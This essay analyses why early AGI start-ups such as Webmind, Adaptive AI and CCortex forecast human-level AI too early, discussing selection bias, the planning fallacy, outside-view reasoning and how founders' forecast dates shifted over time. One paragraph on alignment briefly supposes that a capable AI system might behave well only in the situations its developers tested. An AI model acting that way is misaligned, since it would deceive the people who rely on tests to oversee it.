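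John Taylor, an emeritus professor of mathematics who directed the Centre for Neural Networks at King's College London, set himself a shorter deadline. According to Times Higher Education, he aimed to build an electronic brain with the language of a six-year-old by 2003. It would link neural networks in sequences modelled on how communication flows in the brain, whereas most language software relied on rules and a fixed vocabulary. He thought the approach might eventually produce a limited form of consciousness. No program talked like a six-year-old in 2003. Taylor's case matters here mainly because his forecast can't be attributed to inexperience or to working outside universities.

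Hugo de Garis promised an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, a claim that was easier to check. He led the eight-year project at ATR, a research laboratory in Japan, and Genobyte, a company in Colorado, built the hardware under contract. By January 1999, the planned machine was to contain nearly 40 million neurons, when most other specialists worked with a few hundred (Bioprocess Online, 1999). De Garis recalled that many colleagues had "thought I was nuts". The machine was remarkable engineering, but it had only about 4% of the neurons he had promised. He later moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which went bankrupt in 2001.

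Even a billion neurons would not have made a mind, because the people who had to design the brain did not know how. De Garis's machine used simulated evolution to produce networks of about 1,000 neurons, each in about a second, so it could evolve a full set of 32,000 in about nine hours. But it sped up only that part of the job. People still had to specify what each network should do and how to connect them all. If an engineer needed an hour to specify and check one network, the full set would take about 16 years of working time.

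### A cortex without a date

Artificial Development, a Californian company, announced an even larger artificial brain in September 2003. The company's founder, Marcos Guillen, had made his money from an Internet provider in Spain. His system, CCortex, would imitate the human cortex with 20 billion simulated neurons that communicate in brief spikes, as real ones do. SpaceDaily quoted Guillen as calling CCortex several orders of magnitude larger than any other research effort.

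*Human Neural Network Simulation* (Chou, 2003) contains notes on the talk in which Guillen presented the plan. Guillen allowed 1,000 connections for each neuron, or 20 trillion in total, and calculated that a full emulation would need at most 250 teraflops, or 250 trillion operations a second. *Supercomputer-based neural net to mimic the brain planned* (KurzweilAI, 2003) gives only 2 trillion connections and a cluster speed of 4.8 teraflops, about a fiftieth of the speed in his upper estimate. He expected to make up the difference by compressing the data and updating only active neurons. Both methods were sensible, but he could not know whether they would be enough until he knew what the network had to do.

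The audience asked about that gap. Guillen said his team were all computer people, with no neurologists, and that nobody had yet put the existing research together. Goertzel asked how the system would handle language, and Guillen answered that this was "way ahead of us". The company listed human-level abilities among its lines of research, but Guillen gave no year for them. Two years later a sceptical blogger, in *Artificial Development* (2005), quoted the company as still building its network and asked why anyone would try to sell something they clearly did not have.

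Guillen named no year, so no count of failed forecasts can include him. The same must be true of other builders who gave no dates. A collection of dated promises therefore over-represents people who were willing to make them, and these cases don't show that everyone who tried to build general intelligence expected it soon.

### Cyc, or what steady funding bought

Goertzel and Voss both compared their work with Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Lenat thought computers lacked common sense, so his staff wrote down, in a formal language, the facts that people take for granted. Goertzel described the goal as a program that could use everything a ten-year-old knows. Cyc was nearly the opposite of a seed AI, because people supplied the knowledge and the program learned little on its own.

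By 2001 Cyc had been running for 17 years, more than three times as long as the five years of funding Goertzel wished he had raised. He wrote that the project had produced a very big database and some obscure products, but no popular products and no thinking program. He was not sure how it had stayed funded. Voss thought there was still a long way to go, because people know a staggering number of facts. He also thought the database had no way to acquire knowledge on its own.

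Voss also raised what philosophers call the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols in a program come to mean anything to the program itself. He doubted that a computer would have any concept of cats and dogs if programmers entered facts about them but it had never seen or dealt with an animal.

Goertzel brought up Cyc to show that slow progress towards real AI did not have to kill a company, and he was right about that. But Cyc also had what he and Voss said they needed, which was years of paid work on a single design. Neither thought more money would rescue Cyc, because they considered its design wrong. An outsider weighing a promise of the form "fund us and we will succeed" also had to judge whether Webmind's or Adaptive AI's design was right, and the size of the budget did not help with that.

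Goertzel also judged Lenat's Cyc more strictly than he wanted investors to judge Webmind. He criticized Cyc for producing neither a thinking machine nor successful products, but in the same memoir he asked for patience with Webmind's engine, which had produced neither. He could fairly reply that Webmind had had about three years and Cyc 17. That reply is no longer persuasive, because the line of work he began at Webmind is now more than 17 years old.

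### What the builders thought of one another

Voss and Shane Legg surveyed other projects in Voss's 2002 paper. They judged Novamente probably the closest to their own, because it also aimed at general intelligence rather than competence in one niche. Legg had worked for Goertzel, so he was not judging a stranger's project.

Voss and Legg described Novamente as a hybrid. At the lower level, activation spread through a network much as in a neural net. At the higher level, the designers had built in ways to represent logical, causal and spatial relations. Voss and Legg conceded that this made the system's internal state easier to understand, but they argued that the built-in parts "open the door" to faults that had troubled AI for fifty years. Hand-written reasoning methods carry the programmers' assumptions about meaning, which the system has not learned from its surroundings. The resulting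 system may be brittle, breaking down in conditions nobody planned for. Voss and Legg claimed that their own design avoided this because all of its knowledge would come from interaction with an environment.

Their criticism was reasonable, and Webmind's trouble with handwritten grammar supports it. It also applied to Voss's own later work. Although he had seen the fault in someone else's design, he added so many rules for his call-centre customers that they became an obstacle.

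Elsewhere in the paper, Voss rejected most of the other routes. He counted two attempts among the field's disappointments: getting intelligence by "combining masses of dumb agents" and getting meaningful conversation out of an isolated network of symbols. He named no one, but the first is a dismissive description of Goertzel's theory of mind, and the second fits Hal, whose only input was a stream of characters. Voss also thought it was a mistake to insist on biological realism, as Guillen did, or to evolve an intelligence, which was close to de Garis's approach.

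The others disagreed with him just as firmly. Treister-Goren and Hutchens held that a machine could learn language through the language channel alone, and that building in assumptions about the mind would "pollute" Hal with imperfect knowledge. Goertzel thought simpler designs would not work, and wrote that the many other teams that had worked on AI for years had "all run into dead ends".

At least some of these people had to be wrong about something important. If built-in reasoning is a fatal flaw, Goertzel could not have met his dates with any amount of money. If a simple learner cannot make progress without built-in reasoning, Voss and Ai could not have met theirs. All of them were confident in their approaches, so a builder's confidence is poor evidence that his approach is right.

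The builders' disagreement gives an outsider reason to discount each one's confidence in their own design. If five builders each give their own design a 60% chance of working and each rival design 10%, an investor with no reason to trust one builder over another might average their opinions and give every design a 20% chance. The investor can depart from the average if one builder has better evidence than the rest, such as a working demonstration. In 2002 no builder had a demonstration that settled which design would work.

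The builders' disagreement undermines an argument they relied on, that a person who has thought hard about the whole problem for years can tell when a design is complete. Several people had done that and reached incompatible conclusions. The disagreement does not show that all the designs were wrong. There may be several ways to build a mind, just as aeroplanes and helicopters both fly, and a builder may be right about his own design but mistaken about a rival's, which he knows much less well. Nor does it show that AGI was far off, because one correct design would have been enough.

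### Did they believe their own dates?

The builders disagreed about design, which makes their agreement about timing more striking. Nearly all their dates fell within about ten years, and nearly all were too early. There are three likely reasons, which can all apply to the same person. The builders may have sincerely misjudged the work, they may have shortened their dates to attract money, and people who expected a long wait may never have founded such ventures.

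Some evidence supports the suspicion that founders who need money name earlier dates. Goertzel's upper estimate for a first version fell from four years to two in the weeks when Webmind ran out of cash. Ai, which had full backing, allowed itself ten years. Guillen, who told his audience that he was paying for everything himself, gave no date for human-level ability. But three cases could easily fit this pattern by chance.

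Webmind's bankruptcy notice, presumably written with possible rescuers in mind, contained a bigger promise than the team's own technical schedule, with a deadline a few months earlier. Salesmanship may explain that difference, but not why the technical schedule was itself early by many years.

Goertzel's conduct when money was plentiful also suggests that he believed his forecasts. In 1999 the founders asked their venture capitalists to invest less because, he explains, they were more optimistic than the investors about how soon revenue would arrive and how easily they could raise more. Someone who invented early dates only to get money would not usually ask for less of it. The request doesn't prove he was sincere, though, since founders also like to keep a larger share of their company.

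The Webmind staff who carried on without pay are stronger evidence. Some worked full time and lived on their savings or their spouses' income, while others worked on the engine around a paid job. They had no investors to impress and were giving up income or free time. But their sacrifice shows only that they thought the project worth continuing, not that they believed a particular date. Some may have stayed for the company of friends or because the market for programmers had collapsed. Those who had stopped believing would have left, so the opinions of the few dozen who remained are a poor guide to what the whole staff thought.

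Private records would be better evidence than any of this of whether founders believed their public dates. A founder who told investors two years and his co-founder ten was making a sales pitch, whereas one who planned his own savings around the two years believed it. Emails and internal schedules from the time would be more reliable than later recollections, because a founder looking back on a missed date has reasons to remember it as more cautious or more conditional than it was.

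### Who becomes a founder

Selection can produce early dates even when nobody is biased. Suppose that AGI is really 40 years away and that researchers' guesses scatter evenly around this, with about two-thirds between 20 and 80 years. If only the most optimistic one in 600 starts a company (the proportion that Voss's caricature of the field left on the right track), a typical founder will expect AGI within about five years, and every founder will be wrong by decades even though the average researcher is exactly right.

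One step in Voss's breakdown removes everyone who thinks human-level AI is impossible or a long way off, which leaves the optimists. This selection also happens over time, as people change their minds. Goertzel recalls that Youlian Troyanov, an engineer at Webmind, seemed to go from believing that AI was easy to believing that it was impossible every few months. Someone like that is more likely to join an AGI company when they think AI is easy and to leave when they think it is impossible.

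Selection explains an early first forecast better than it explains later ones. Someone who guessed low by chance should guess higher after missing a date or two. Between 2007 and 2020, Goertzel hardly changed his estimate of the time remaining. He also writes that his team at Webmind grew more confident every month, even while they had to rebuild the core of the program. This looks more like the planning fallacy, a common form of overconfidence about one's own work. Selection may still play some part, since founders who lose heart stop publishing forecasts.

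Separating the two explanations would require forecasts the same people made before they founded anything. If they already expected AGI soon as students, selection explains much of why founders' forecasts run early. If they moved their dates closer once they had a design of their own, the design probably made them overconfident.

### How far the builders differed from other people

No survey has followed founders in this way, but several have compared groups. For *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011), Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people who attended AGI-09, the 2009 meeting of a conference series that Ben Goertzel had helped start. Respondents gave dates for several milestones at several levels of confidence. For a program that passes the Turing test, the median respondent saw a 10% chance by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

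The respondents were few and unusually sympathetic, yet their middle date was 31 years away. Around the same time, Goertzel was telling another audience that he had seven years left to reach a positive Singularity. Unlike theirs, his forecast was conditional on a serious effort. But when Baum and the two Goertzels asked how the dates would change with a huge increase in funding, which they meant to set at $100 billion, the respondents moved them by only a few years.

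That result casts doubt on the idea that money was the main thing missing. Goertzel could answer that most of the $100 billion, if spread over the whole field, would go to designs he thought hopeless, whereas he wanted a few million for the right one. The other attendees were about as friendly an audience as he could have found, but they evidently did not share his confidence that anybody had the right design.

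In *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) examined predictions that people had already made in public. Of the 257 predictions they collected, 95 gave a usable date for human-level AI. More than a third of these dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whatever the decade. The companies were unusual by that standard because they promised results in a fraction of the time.

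Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, and many people have repeated this. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, later traced the finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public data did not divide the predictors into experts and non-experts.

AI Impacts then sorted the predictors by occupation in *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. It found that people who worked on AGI expected it about as soon as futurists did, and considerably sooner than other AI researchers. That last gap was about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and 60 years or more among the least optimistic.

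The uneven gap is roughly what selection would produce, because somebody who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to work on it. The AGI group lacked people who expected a very long wait, but its optimists were only slightly bolder than those in AI research in general. If working on AGI simply made people more hopeful, dates might have shifted throughout the group. But public predictions are themselves a biased sample, since people who expect AI soon have more reason to talk about it. AI Impacts found that surveys, which also reach people who would not otherwise have published a date, gave medians about ten years later than voluntary statements did.

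## Estimating the effort for a problem that has not been formulated

Bias and selection explain only part of why the founders' dates were too early. An impartial forecaster would also have struggled in 2000 to predict when AGI would arrive, because nobody knew what building it would involve. Goertzel called his team's work on action and learning from experience "the last piece of the mind-puzzle", and Voss maintained that "the pieces of the puzzle are out there now". Someone doing a jigsaw can estimate how long it will take from the picture on the box and the number of pieces, but the builders had no agreed picture and could not tell whether they had all the pieces.

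### Problems without a test or a list

A problem is unformulated if it has no acceptance test, meaning an agreed way to check whether the promised thing has been delivered, and no list of subproblems that anyone knows to be complete. The list matters because people usually estimate effort by dividing a job into parts, comparing each part with something similar and adding up the results. If the list leaves parts out, the total will be too low, however carefully the other parts were estimated.

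Designing a new computer chip is a formulated problem. The designers know in advance which instructions the chip has to carry out, how fast and on how much power, and they can test the finished chip against those requirements. They also know the stages of the work, because earlier chips went through the same ones. The project may still finish late, but mostly because someone misjudged how long a known task would take.

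Fermat's Last Theorem is harder to classify. Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat stated that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. The statement is exact, and mathematicians agreed that settling it required a proof others could check. But for three centuries nobody had a list of steps that would lead to one. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a family of equations that number theorists had studied for other reasons. That left one step, proving the conjecture, which was itself an unsolved problem. Andrew Wiles worked on it for seven years and announced a proof in 1993. The proof had a gap, and he needed another year and Richard Taylor's help to close it.

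Fermat's Last Theorem counts as formulated by this definition because it had an acceptance test, yet nobody in 1700 or 1900 could have estimated the effort needed to prove it. People can use a test to check whether they have finished, but not to measure how much work remains. To estimate that, they also need a list of the steps, each of which has to resemble something people have done before.

Forecasters can also overestimate how long an exactly stated problem will take to solve. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, until about 2054. In September 2026 an AI system apparently solved one. Nobody has formally validated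 the result yet, and Todd thinks that could take several years. If it holds up, the median estimate was about 28 years too late.

In 2000, there was no test for general intelligence and no list of what it required. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) set six goals for version 1.0, including conversing in simple English, learning what its users liked, and predicting economic and political data. An engineer could have written a test for each goal, but not for intelligence itself. Goertzel thought nobody could even begin to devise an IQ test for the program until many intelligent programs of the same type existed, so a proper measure could be developed only after somebody had succeeded.

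Goertzel guessed that "the science of 2050" would include laws stating which structures and processes any sufficiently intelligent system must have, which would amount to a complete list of parts. He did not think a designer needed all of these laws, and he may have been right, since people built good bridges long before they had a theory of structures. But without the laws, he could not know in 2001 that his design was complete.

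The problem of aligning advanced AI, or getting it to do what people intend, has also not been formulated. People disagree about whose intentions should count, and about whether a system should follow an instruction or the purpose behind it. Good behaviour in tests does not show that a system is aligned, because a capable system might behave well only in the situations its developers thought to test. No one has a list of subproblems whose solutions would together be enough, although some people have set dates for solving the whole problem. Some parts of the work have good tests, such as whether a system refuses a particular dangerous request, but a team can make measurable progress on those parts without learning how much work remains.

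The word "agreed" in the definition also causes difficulty. Ai's founders accepted the Turing test and Goertzel rejected it, so the same goal had a test at one company but not at the other. A builder and an investor can write a test into their contract even if the rest of the field would dispute it. Completeness is also a matter of degree, since chip designers too discover tasks they did not expect. It is better to treat problems as more or less formulated than to sort them into two groups. An unformulated problem may also turn out to be easy, because somebody may solve it before anyone has described it properly. Until then, nobody has good grounds for predicting a narrow range of dates.

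### The arithmetic of "three-quarters finished"

When Webmind closed, Goertzel said its engine was three-quarters finished. According to Webmind's bankruptcy notice, development had taken three years so far. At the same pace, the remaining quarter would take one more year. Counting from April 2001, the engine would be finished in April 2002, close to the mid-2002 date in the notice. Goertzel may never have done this calculation, but his figures are consistent.

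The calculation assumes that four years is the true total. If there is also undiscovered work equal to u times the known total, the true total is 4(1 + u) years, the fraction done is 0.75/(1 + u), and the time remaining is 4(1 + u) − 3 years.

| Undiscovered work, as a multiple of the known total | True total | Fraction done | Time remaining | Finishing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 75% | 1 year | April 2002 |
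| 1 | 8 years | 37.5% | 5 years | April 2006 |
| 2 | 12 years | 25% | 9 years | April 2010 |
| 4 | 20 years | 15% | 17 years | April 2018 |

If a team believes it has done a fraction f of the work, and the undiscovered work is u times the known total, the time remaining is 1 + u/(1 − f) times as long as the team expects. When u = 1, the fraction done is half what the team believes, but the time remaining is about twice as long as expected for a team that thinks it is 10% finished, five times as long at 75%, and eleven times as long at 90%. Undiscovered work therefore distorts the estimate most when the builders think they are closest to finishing. Goertzel and his colleagues estimated that 85–90% of the code was finished a month before the company closed.

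A clever shortcut could have saved Webmind at most the one remaining year, but there was no limit to how much extra work the team might discover.

The company's history gives a rough idea of how large u can be. In early 1998 Goertzel seems to have hoped for intelligent conversation after about a year. By April 2001 his figures implied a total of four years. If both figures are right, building the program had revealed extra work equal to three times the original total. A second discovery on the same scale would have made the true total 16 years and moved the finishing date to April 2014. This suggests that the middle rows of the table are not especially pessimistic, though the evidence is weak because the one-year figure comes from a later remark rather than a plan.

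An experienced outsider could have warned Goertzel about some of this work, because many big software projects have trouble running across several machines or have to rewrite their core. He writes in his memoir that he had no experience of large-scale software engineering when he started. But nobody could have told him how to teach a program the meaning of words, or how to make it learn its own actions, because nobody had done either. Other tasks emerged only after the team completed earlier ones. For example, the engineers could not discover how badly the program's hundreds of settings interfered with one another until all the modules were running together.

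The fraction done is also ambiguous when a team starts again. About two months after the closure, Goertzel and fewer than half of the former AI staff were working as the Real AI Institute, a non-profit that asked the public for donations. In its appeal, the institute said Webmind had come "perhaps 3/4 of the way toward the end goal" and also that "we are starting over" with a leaner program. Both statements can be true if the three-quarters refers to what the team had learned, which it could still use in a new program. But while the team could count lines of code, it had no way to measure its knowledge or to say how much a thinking machine would require.

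The institute nevertheless expected to launch a "baby digital mind" on its website by the end of March 2002. Five years after that date, Goertzel's program was learning to play fetch. The institute had asked for $500,000 by the end of August 2001 to cover a year's living expenses for two scientists in the United States and twelve scientists and engineers in Brazil. Its appeal named the need for living expenses as the only thing that could stop the team. The institute made no allowance for undiscovered work, or for the likelihood that a team less than half as large would need more than twice as long to do the same work.

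### How fast the dates moved away

Slippage is the change in a person's predicted date between two forecasts, divided by the time between those forecasts. Suppose a builder says in 2000 that AGI will arrive in 2005. If in 2003 he still says 2005, the slippage is 0 and the project is on schedule. If in 2003 he says 2008, the slippage is 1, because three years have passed and AGI is still five years away. Slippage above 1 means that the goal is receding, and negative slippage means that the predicted date has moved earlier.

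To apply this to the founders' forecasts, we can take the midpoint of each range. Voss's range of three to six years from December 2005 has its midpoint in mid-2010. The range in his recent post, 18 to 24 months from around January 2026, has its midpoint in autumn 2027. Webmind's notice of April 2001 named mid-2002. The range of five to twenty years that Mind Matters reported from Goertzel in July 2020 gives early 2033, and the range of three to eight years in Live Science gives about September 2029.

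| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss | December 2005, for mid-2010 | About January 2026, for autumn 2027 | 0.9 |
| Goertzel | April 2001, for mid-2002 | March 2024, for September 2029 | 1.2 |
| Goertzel | April 2001, for mid-2002 | July 2020, for early 2033 | 1.6 |
| Goertzel | July 2020, for early 2033 | March 2024, for September 2029 | −0.9 |

Goertzel's predicted date receded for nearly twenty years and then came closer, a change that his overall figure of 1.2 does not show. The date has hardly moved since 2024. The range he gave Shapira, with 2029 in the middle and 2027 or 2032 as alternatives, is the same as the one reported in Live Science.

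The exact figures depend on choices that a reader could make differently. In April 2001 Goertzel put the first version 18 to 24 months away, and he expected a human-competitive version within a couple of years of that. If the human-competitive version is the target, his slippage from 2001 to 2024 falls to 1.1. Using the ends of the ranges instead of the midpoints gives a slippage between about 0.8 and 0.95 for Voss, and between 1.1 and 1.3 for Goertzel if his starting point is still mid-2002.

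A slippage near 1 is also less informative than it looks. A forecast date is the date the forecast is made plus the time remaining, so slippage equals 1 plus the ratio of the change in time remaining to the years between forecasts. If someone predicts AGI within five years and does so again twenty years later, their slippage must be between 0.75 and 1.25. The time remaining is more useful for Voss. His estimate fell from 4.5 years to 1.75, so after twenty years he considered himself less than three years closer.

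The conditions also changed. Voss's 2005 forecast had no funding condition, but his 2026 forecast required about fifty more people. Goertzel's earlier forecast was about his own funded team, and his later one was about the whole field. A forecast that starts only when the money arrives has a slippage of exactly 1 until then, even if the builder has judged the work perfectly. Goertzel makes a similar defense of his old ten-year forecast to Shapira, saying that humanity "certainly didn't" try hard enough until ChatGPT led governments and large companies to take the subject seriously.

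That explanation fits Webmind's funded years less well. If Goertzel's expected date of success was early 1999 when the seed money arrived and mid-2002 when the company closed, his slippage over those three years was about 1.1 years per year. That calculation again relies on a remark he made afterwards, and a single case proves little, but it suggests that the work itself was growing.

Forecast dates can also move closer very quickly. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports forecasts by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029. His slippage over those ten months is about −5. No project could keep completing six years of planned work each year, so this figure mostly reflects a change in his estimate of how much work was needed.

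### The planning fallacy and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the idea of the planning fallacy in 1979. *Backward planning*, a study of how people predict completion times, describes it as a form of optimism in which people underestimate how long a task will take, even though they know that similar tasks took longer in the past. They therefore often have the information to make a better estimate but do not use it.

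In one study from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their senior theses. On average, the students expected to take 33.9 days, or 27.4 if everything went as well as possible and 48.6 if everything went as badly as possible. They actually took 55.5 days, about a week longer than their average worst-case estimate, and only about 30% finished in the time they had predicted.

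Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated how long they would take to finish their own tasks, but not how long others would take. When predicting, they imagined how their plan would unfold and gave little thought to relevant experience. When they did consider past delays, they explained them in ways that made the delays seem irrelevant to the present task.

In his overview of April 2001, Goertzel similarly thought that the Cog project at MIT, which was building up from animal-like perception and movement, might succeed "but only after decades", while he gave his own project about two years. He also explained why earlier failures did not apply to him. In his account, the makers of the Connection Machine had fine hardware but no equally detailed design for a mind, and the Japanese government's Fifth Generation project had tried to put all the pieces together without an underlying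 theory of mind. He thought the field had wrongly concluded from the latter failure that integrated systems were a bad idea. These explanations may be correct, but anyone can find differences between past projects and their own, and the Fifth Generation's leaders could have done the same.

The usual remedy is the outside view, which estimates a project from how similar projects turned out, not from its own plan. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a method that Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo proposed. The planner gathers a reference class of similar projects, finds the distribution of their durations or costs, and compares the new project with it. If half of fifty comparable accounting systems took at least twice as long as planned, the planner of the fifty-first should expect about an even chance of the same. In his essay *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns that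 the result will sound "hideously long" and will ignore the reasons why this project is special, but he tells readers to believe it anyway.

The planning fallacy alone is too small to explain the founders' errors. The students took about 1.6 times as long as they expected to finish their theses. With the same proportional overrun, Webmind's one remaining year would have become 20 months, ending in late 2002, and Voss's 4.5 years would have become a little over seven, ending in spring 2013. But the students had a formulated task, with examiners who could judge whether a thesis was acceptable and a new set of finished theses every year. Work the founders did not yet know was needed could account for much of the remaining error.

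### When nobody has finished

An objection to using the outside view for AGI is that the method requires completed cases, and there were none. In his essay, Yudkowsky recommends it only for tasks broadly similar to a class of earlier projects. A builder could reasonably have said in 2001 that the time taken to build accounting systems was no guide to the time needed to build a thinking machine, and that an average of unfinished projects does not give a finishing date.

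One reply is that failed attempts are evidence too. In Goertzel's own survey, four earlier efforts towards general intelligence had failed or largely given up the goal: Cyc, the Connection Machine, the Fifth Generation and Soar, a general problem-solving program that he thought had shifted to cognitive science. If every rate of success seemed equally likely at the start, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n straight failures. After four failures, the chance is one in six. The rule does not estimate when success will come, but it is a much more cautious starting point than Goertzel's belief that his team would succeed if it had the money.

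The answer depends heavily on which attempts count. If the projects of the 1950s and 1960s do, the chance falls well below one in six. Goertzel thought computers had only just become powerful enough, so he could dismiss every earlier failure as irrelevant, and the rule would then give a chance of one in two. Projects that are still running also provide some evidence. By 2001 Cyc had been going for 17 years, so at least one serious attempt needed longer than that, if it was ever going to work.

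A forecaster can also use past predictions, rather than past projects, as the reference class. Nobody had completed AGI, but many people had predicted it, and some of their deadlines had passed. Those predictions had complete records, all of them failures. The weakness of this method is that a forecaster who relied on it would always predict "not yet", which would be correct every year until AGI arrived but would miss its arrival.

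Todd gives a recent reason to take that weakness seriously. He compared forecasts of AI with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who allowed six to 18 months for whatever they promised in six would have done well. Goertzel's 2001 forecasts needed a much larger correction. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most of his comparisons concern benchmarks and revenue, which anyone can measure. They show that forecasters can be too cautious, but not how to predict when a goal with no agreed test will be reached.

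One can also extrapolate something measurable that seems to limit progress. Goertzel told Shapira that Kurzweil did this in 2005 by plotting the growth of computing power and concluding that an ordinary computer would match the capability of a human brain by about 2029. Kurzweil assumed that software would then catch up, and he needed no design for a mind or list of its parts. When Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known how hard people would try, Goertzel replied that the curves already reflected people's habit of investing only in what has been shown to work.

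Goertzel now praises Kurzweil for looking at the data. If AGI arrives around 2029, Kurzweil's method will look much better than the builders' plans. However, his forecast depended mostly on an assumption about software that nobody could have tested in 2005. One successful extrapolation would also be weak evidence for the method, because a forecaster can choose from many trends.

### A missing insight or a vast engineering task

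Estimates also differ because people imagine the unsolved part of AGI in different ways. Some think it resembles an open problem in mathematics, which one person or a small group may suddenly see how to solve. Others compare it to settling Mars, which would require many people to build many things.

If an insight is missing, a small team has a real chance of finding it, because it does not need much money and a larger rival may have no advantage. But nobody can predict when they will find it. If a team has a 20% chance in any given year, the average wait is five years, and it is still five years after a year without success. An honest team would then keep saying "about five years", and its slippage would be 1. This is a charitable explanation of why Goertzel's estimates changed so little. It becomes less believable with time, because a team with those odds has only about a 1% chance of going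 twenty years without success. Long before that, the team should suspect that its yearly chance is lower than 20%.

If AGI is a vast engineering task, the effort can in principle be estimated, but the task is probably too large for a small company. Goertzel's 2010 plan called for 165 person-years of work. If the true figure were 10,000, his team of 33 would need about 300 years. The comparison with Mars is also weak, because planners can already divide a Mars settlement into rockets, fuel, life support and so on, whereas nobody could draw up such a list for AGI. Some people imagine building AGI by assembling thousands of narrow programs, each with one skill. They still have to explain what would make those programs act as a single mind, and that explanation might be the missing insight.

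One argument for a compact solution is that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, only some of which concerns the brain, so evolution cannot have specified millions of complicated parts one by one. But a genome does nothing without a cell to read it, and a child's mind also needs years in a suitable environment. Even if a short design exists, it may be very hard to find. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was hard to find, although Wiles's main paper on it is only about a hundred pages long.

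The builders promised both a small team and an early date, but they could not justify both if AGI still required either a new insight or a vast engineering effort. A small team might find the insight, but no one could predict when, and the engineering could be scheduled but would need far more people. Goertzel and Voss believed that they had already had the insight and that the remaining engineering was modest. That position is consistent, and for a correct design it could even be true. But it made every date depend on their theory of intelligence being right and complete, which they could not demonstrate.

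Goertzel (2007) came close to acknowledging the difficulty when he compared two routes to AGI. The first was to map what the brain does and emulate it, which he considered slow but almost certain to work eventually. He guessed that this would take until around 2040. The second was to design a mind using computer science, and his 2020 date applied to this route. He called it riskier and admitted, "Maybe we're not smart enough, maybe the designs we think of will fail." A forecast for a risky route needs a wide range of dates, including the possibility that it never succeeds, but Goertzel gave his audience a single year.

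His more recent remarks to Shapira combine the two pictures. He says the ideas needed for AGI already exist in the history of the field and people mainly have to integrate them, which sounds like engineering. But he also says current systems cannot keep learning without forgetting what they knew, and that fixing this requires better fundamental learning algorithms. He adds that researchers probably need many machines even to run the experiments. If he is right, a small team could have the necessary talent and still be unable to find out whether its ideas work.

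## What later progress needed, and how today's forecasts differ

### An engineer from both companies

Shane Legg worked for both Goertzel and Voss before he co-founded DeepMind. Stackforce's *Shane Legg*, a career profile of uncertain accuracy, lists him as an engineer at Goertzel's Webmind from September 1999 to May 2001 and at Voss's new company, Adaptive Intelligence Inc, from January to October 2002. He returned to university in 2003, according to Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence*. His doctoral supervisor was Marcus Hutter, who had devised a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent machine. Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Although Legg had worked for two earlier AGI companies, he guessed in Patel's October 2023 interview, *Shane Legg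 (DeepMind Founder)*, that DeepMind was "the first AGI company".

Legg told Patel that he formed his AGI timeline around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He accepted the book's claims that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make learning methods that could use more of both steadily more valuable, so people would have a strong incentive to look for them and would probably succeed. Better methods would in turn make computers and data more valuable, attracting further investment. He thought it should become possible during the 2020s to train a program on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he expected this to lead eventually to AGI.

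Legg worked on two designs for a mind around that time, but his forecast did not depend on either. The weak step in his argument was the assumption that strong incentives would lead to a discovery, since people have strong reasons to cure many diseases that still have no cure. But his forecast required only that somebody find a suitable method within about twenty years, whereas Goertzel's and Voss's forecasts each required that the forecaster had already found one.

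His dates have been unusually stable. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reported that he expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with 90% confidence that it would come between 2018 and 2036. In June 2011 he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. That December he said his prediction was unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or most likely date, of 2025. The mean of such a distribution falls after the date of even odds because it has a long tail of late dates. If the distribution starts on the day he wrote, it implies even odds around 2027 and a 90% chance by about 2036. The two 2011 statements therefore agree closely on the date of even odds but differ by about 14 years on the date by which he gave a 90% chance.

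Legg also predicted that an impressive "proto-AGI" would exist by the end of 2019, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. This single neural network could caption images, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, but it did not process sound.

Legg still gave even odds for 2028 in Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. However, The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that the date now applies to "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Legg expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. If he meant minimal AGI in 2011, his slippage over the following 14 years was 0, and if he meant full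 AGI, it was about 0.2 to 0.4, still far below Voss's 0.9.

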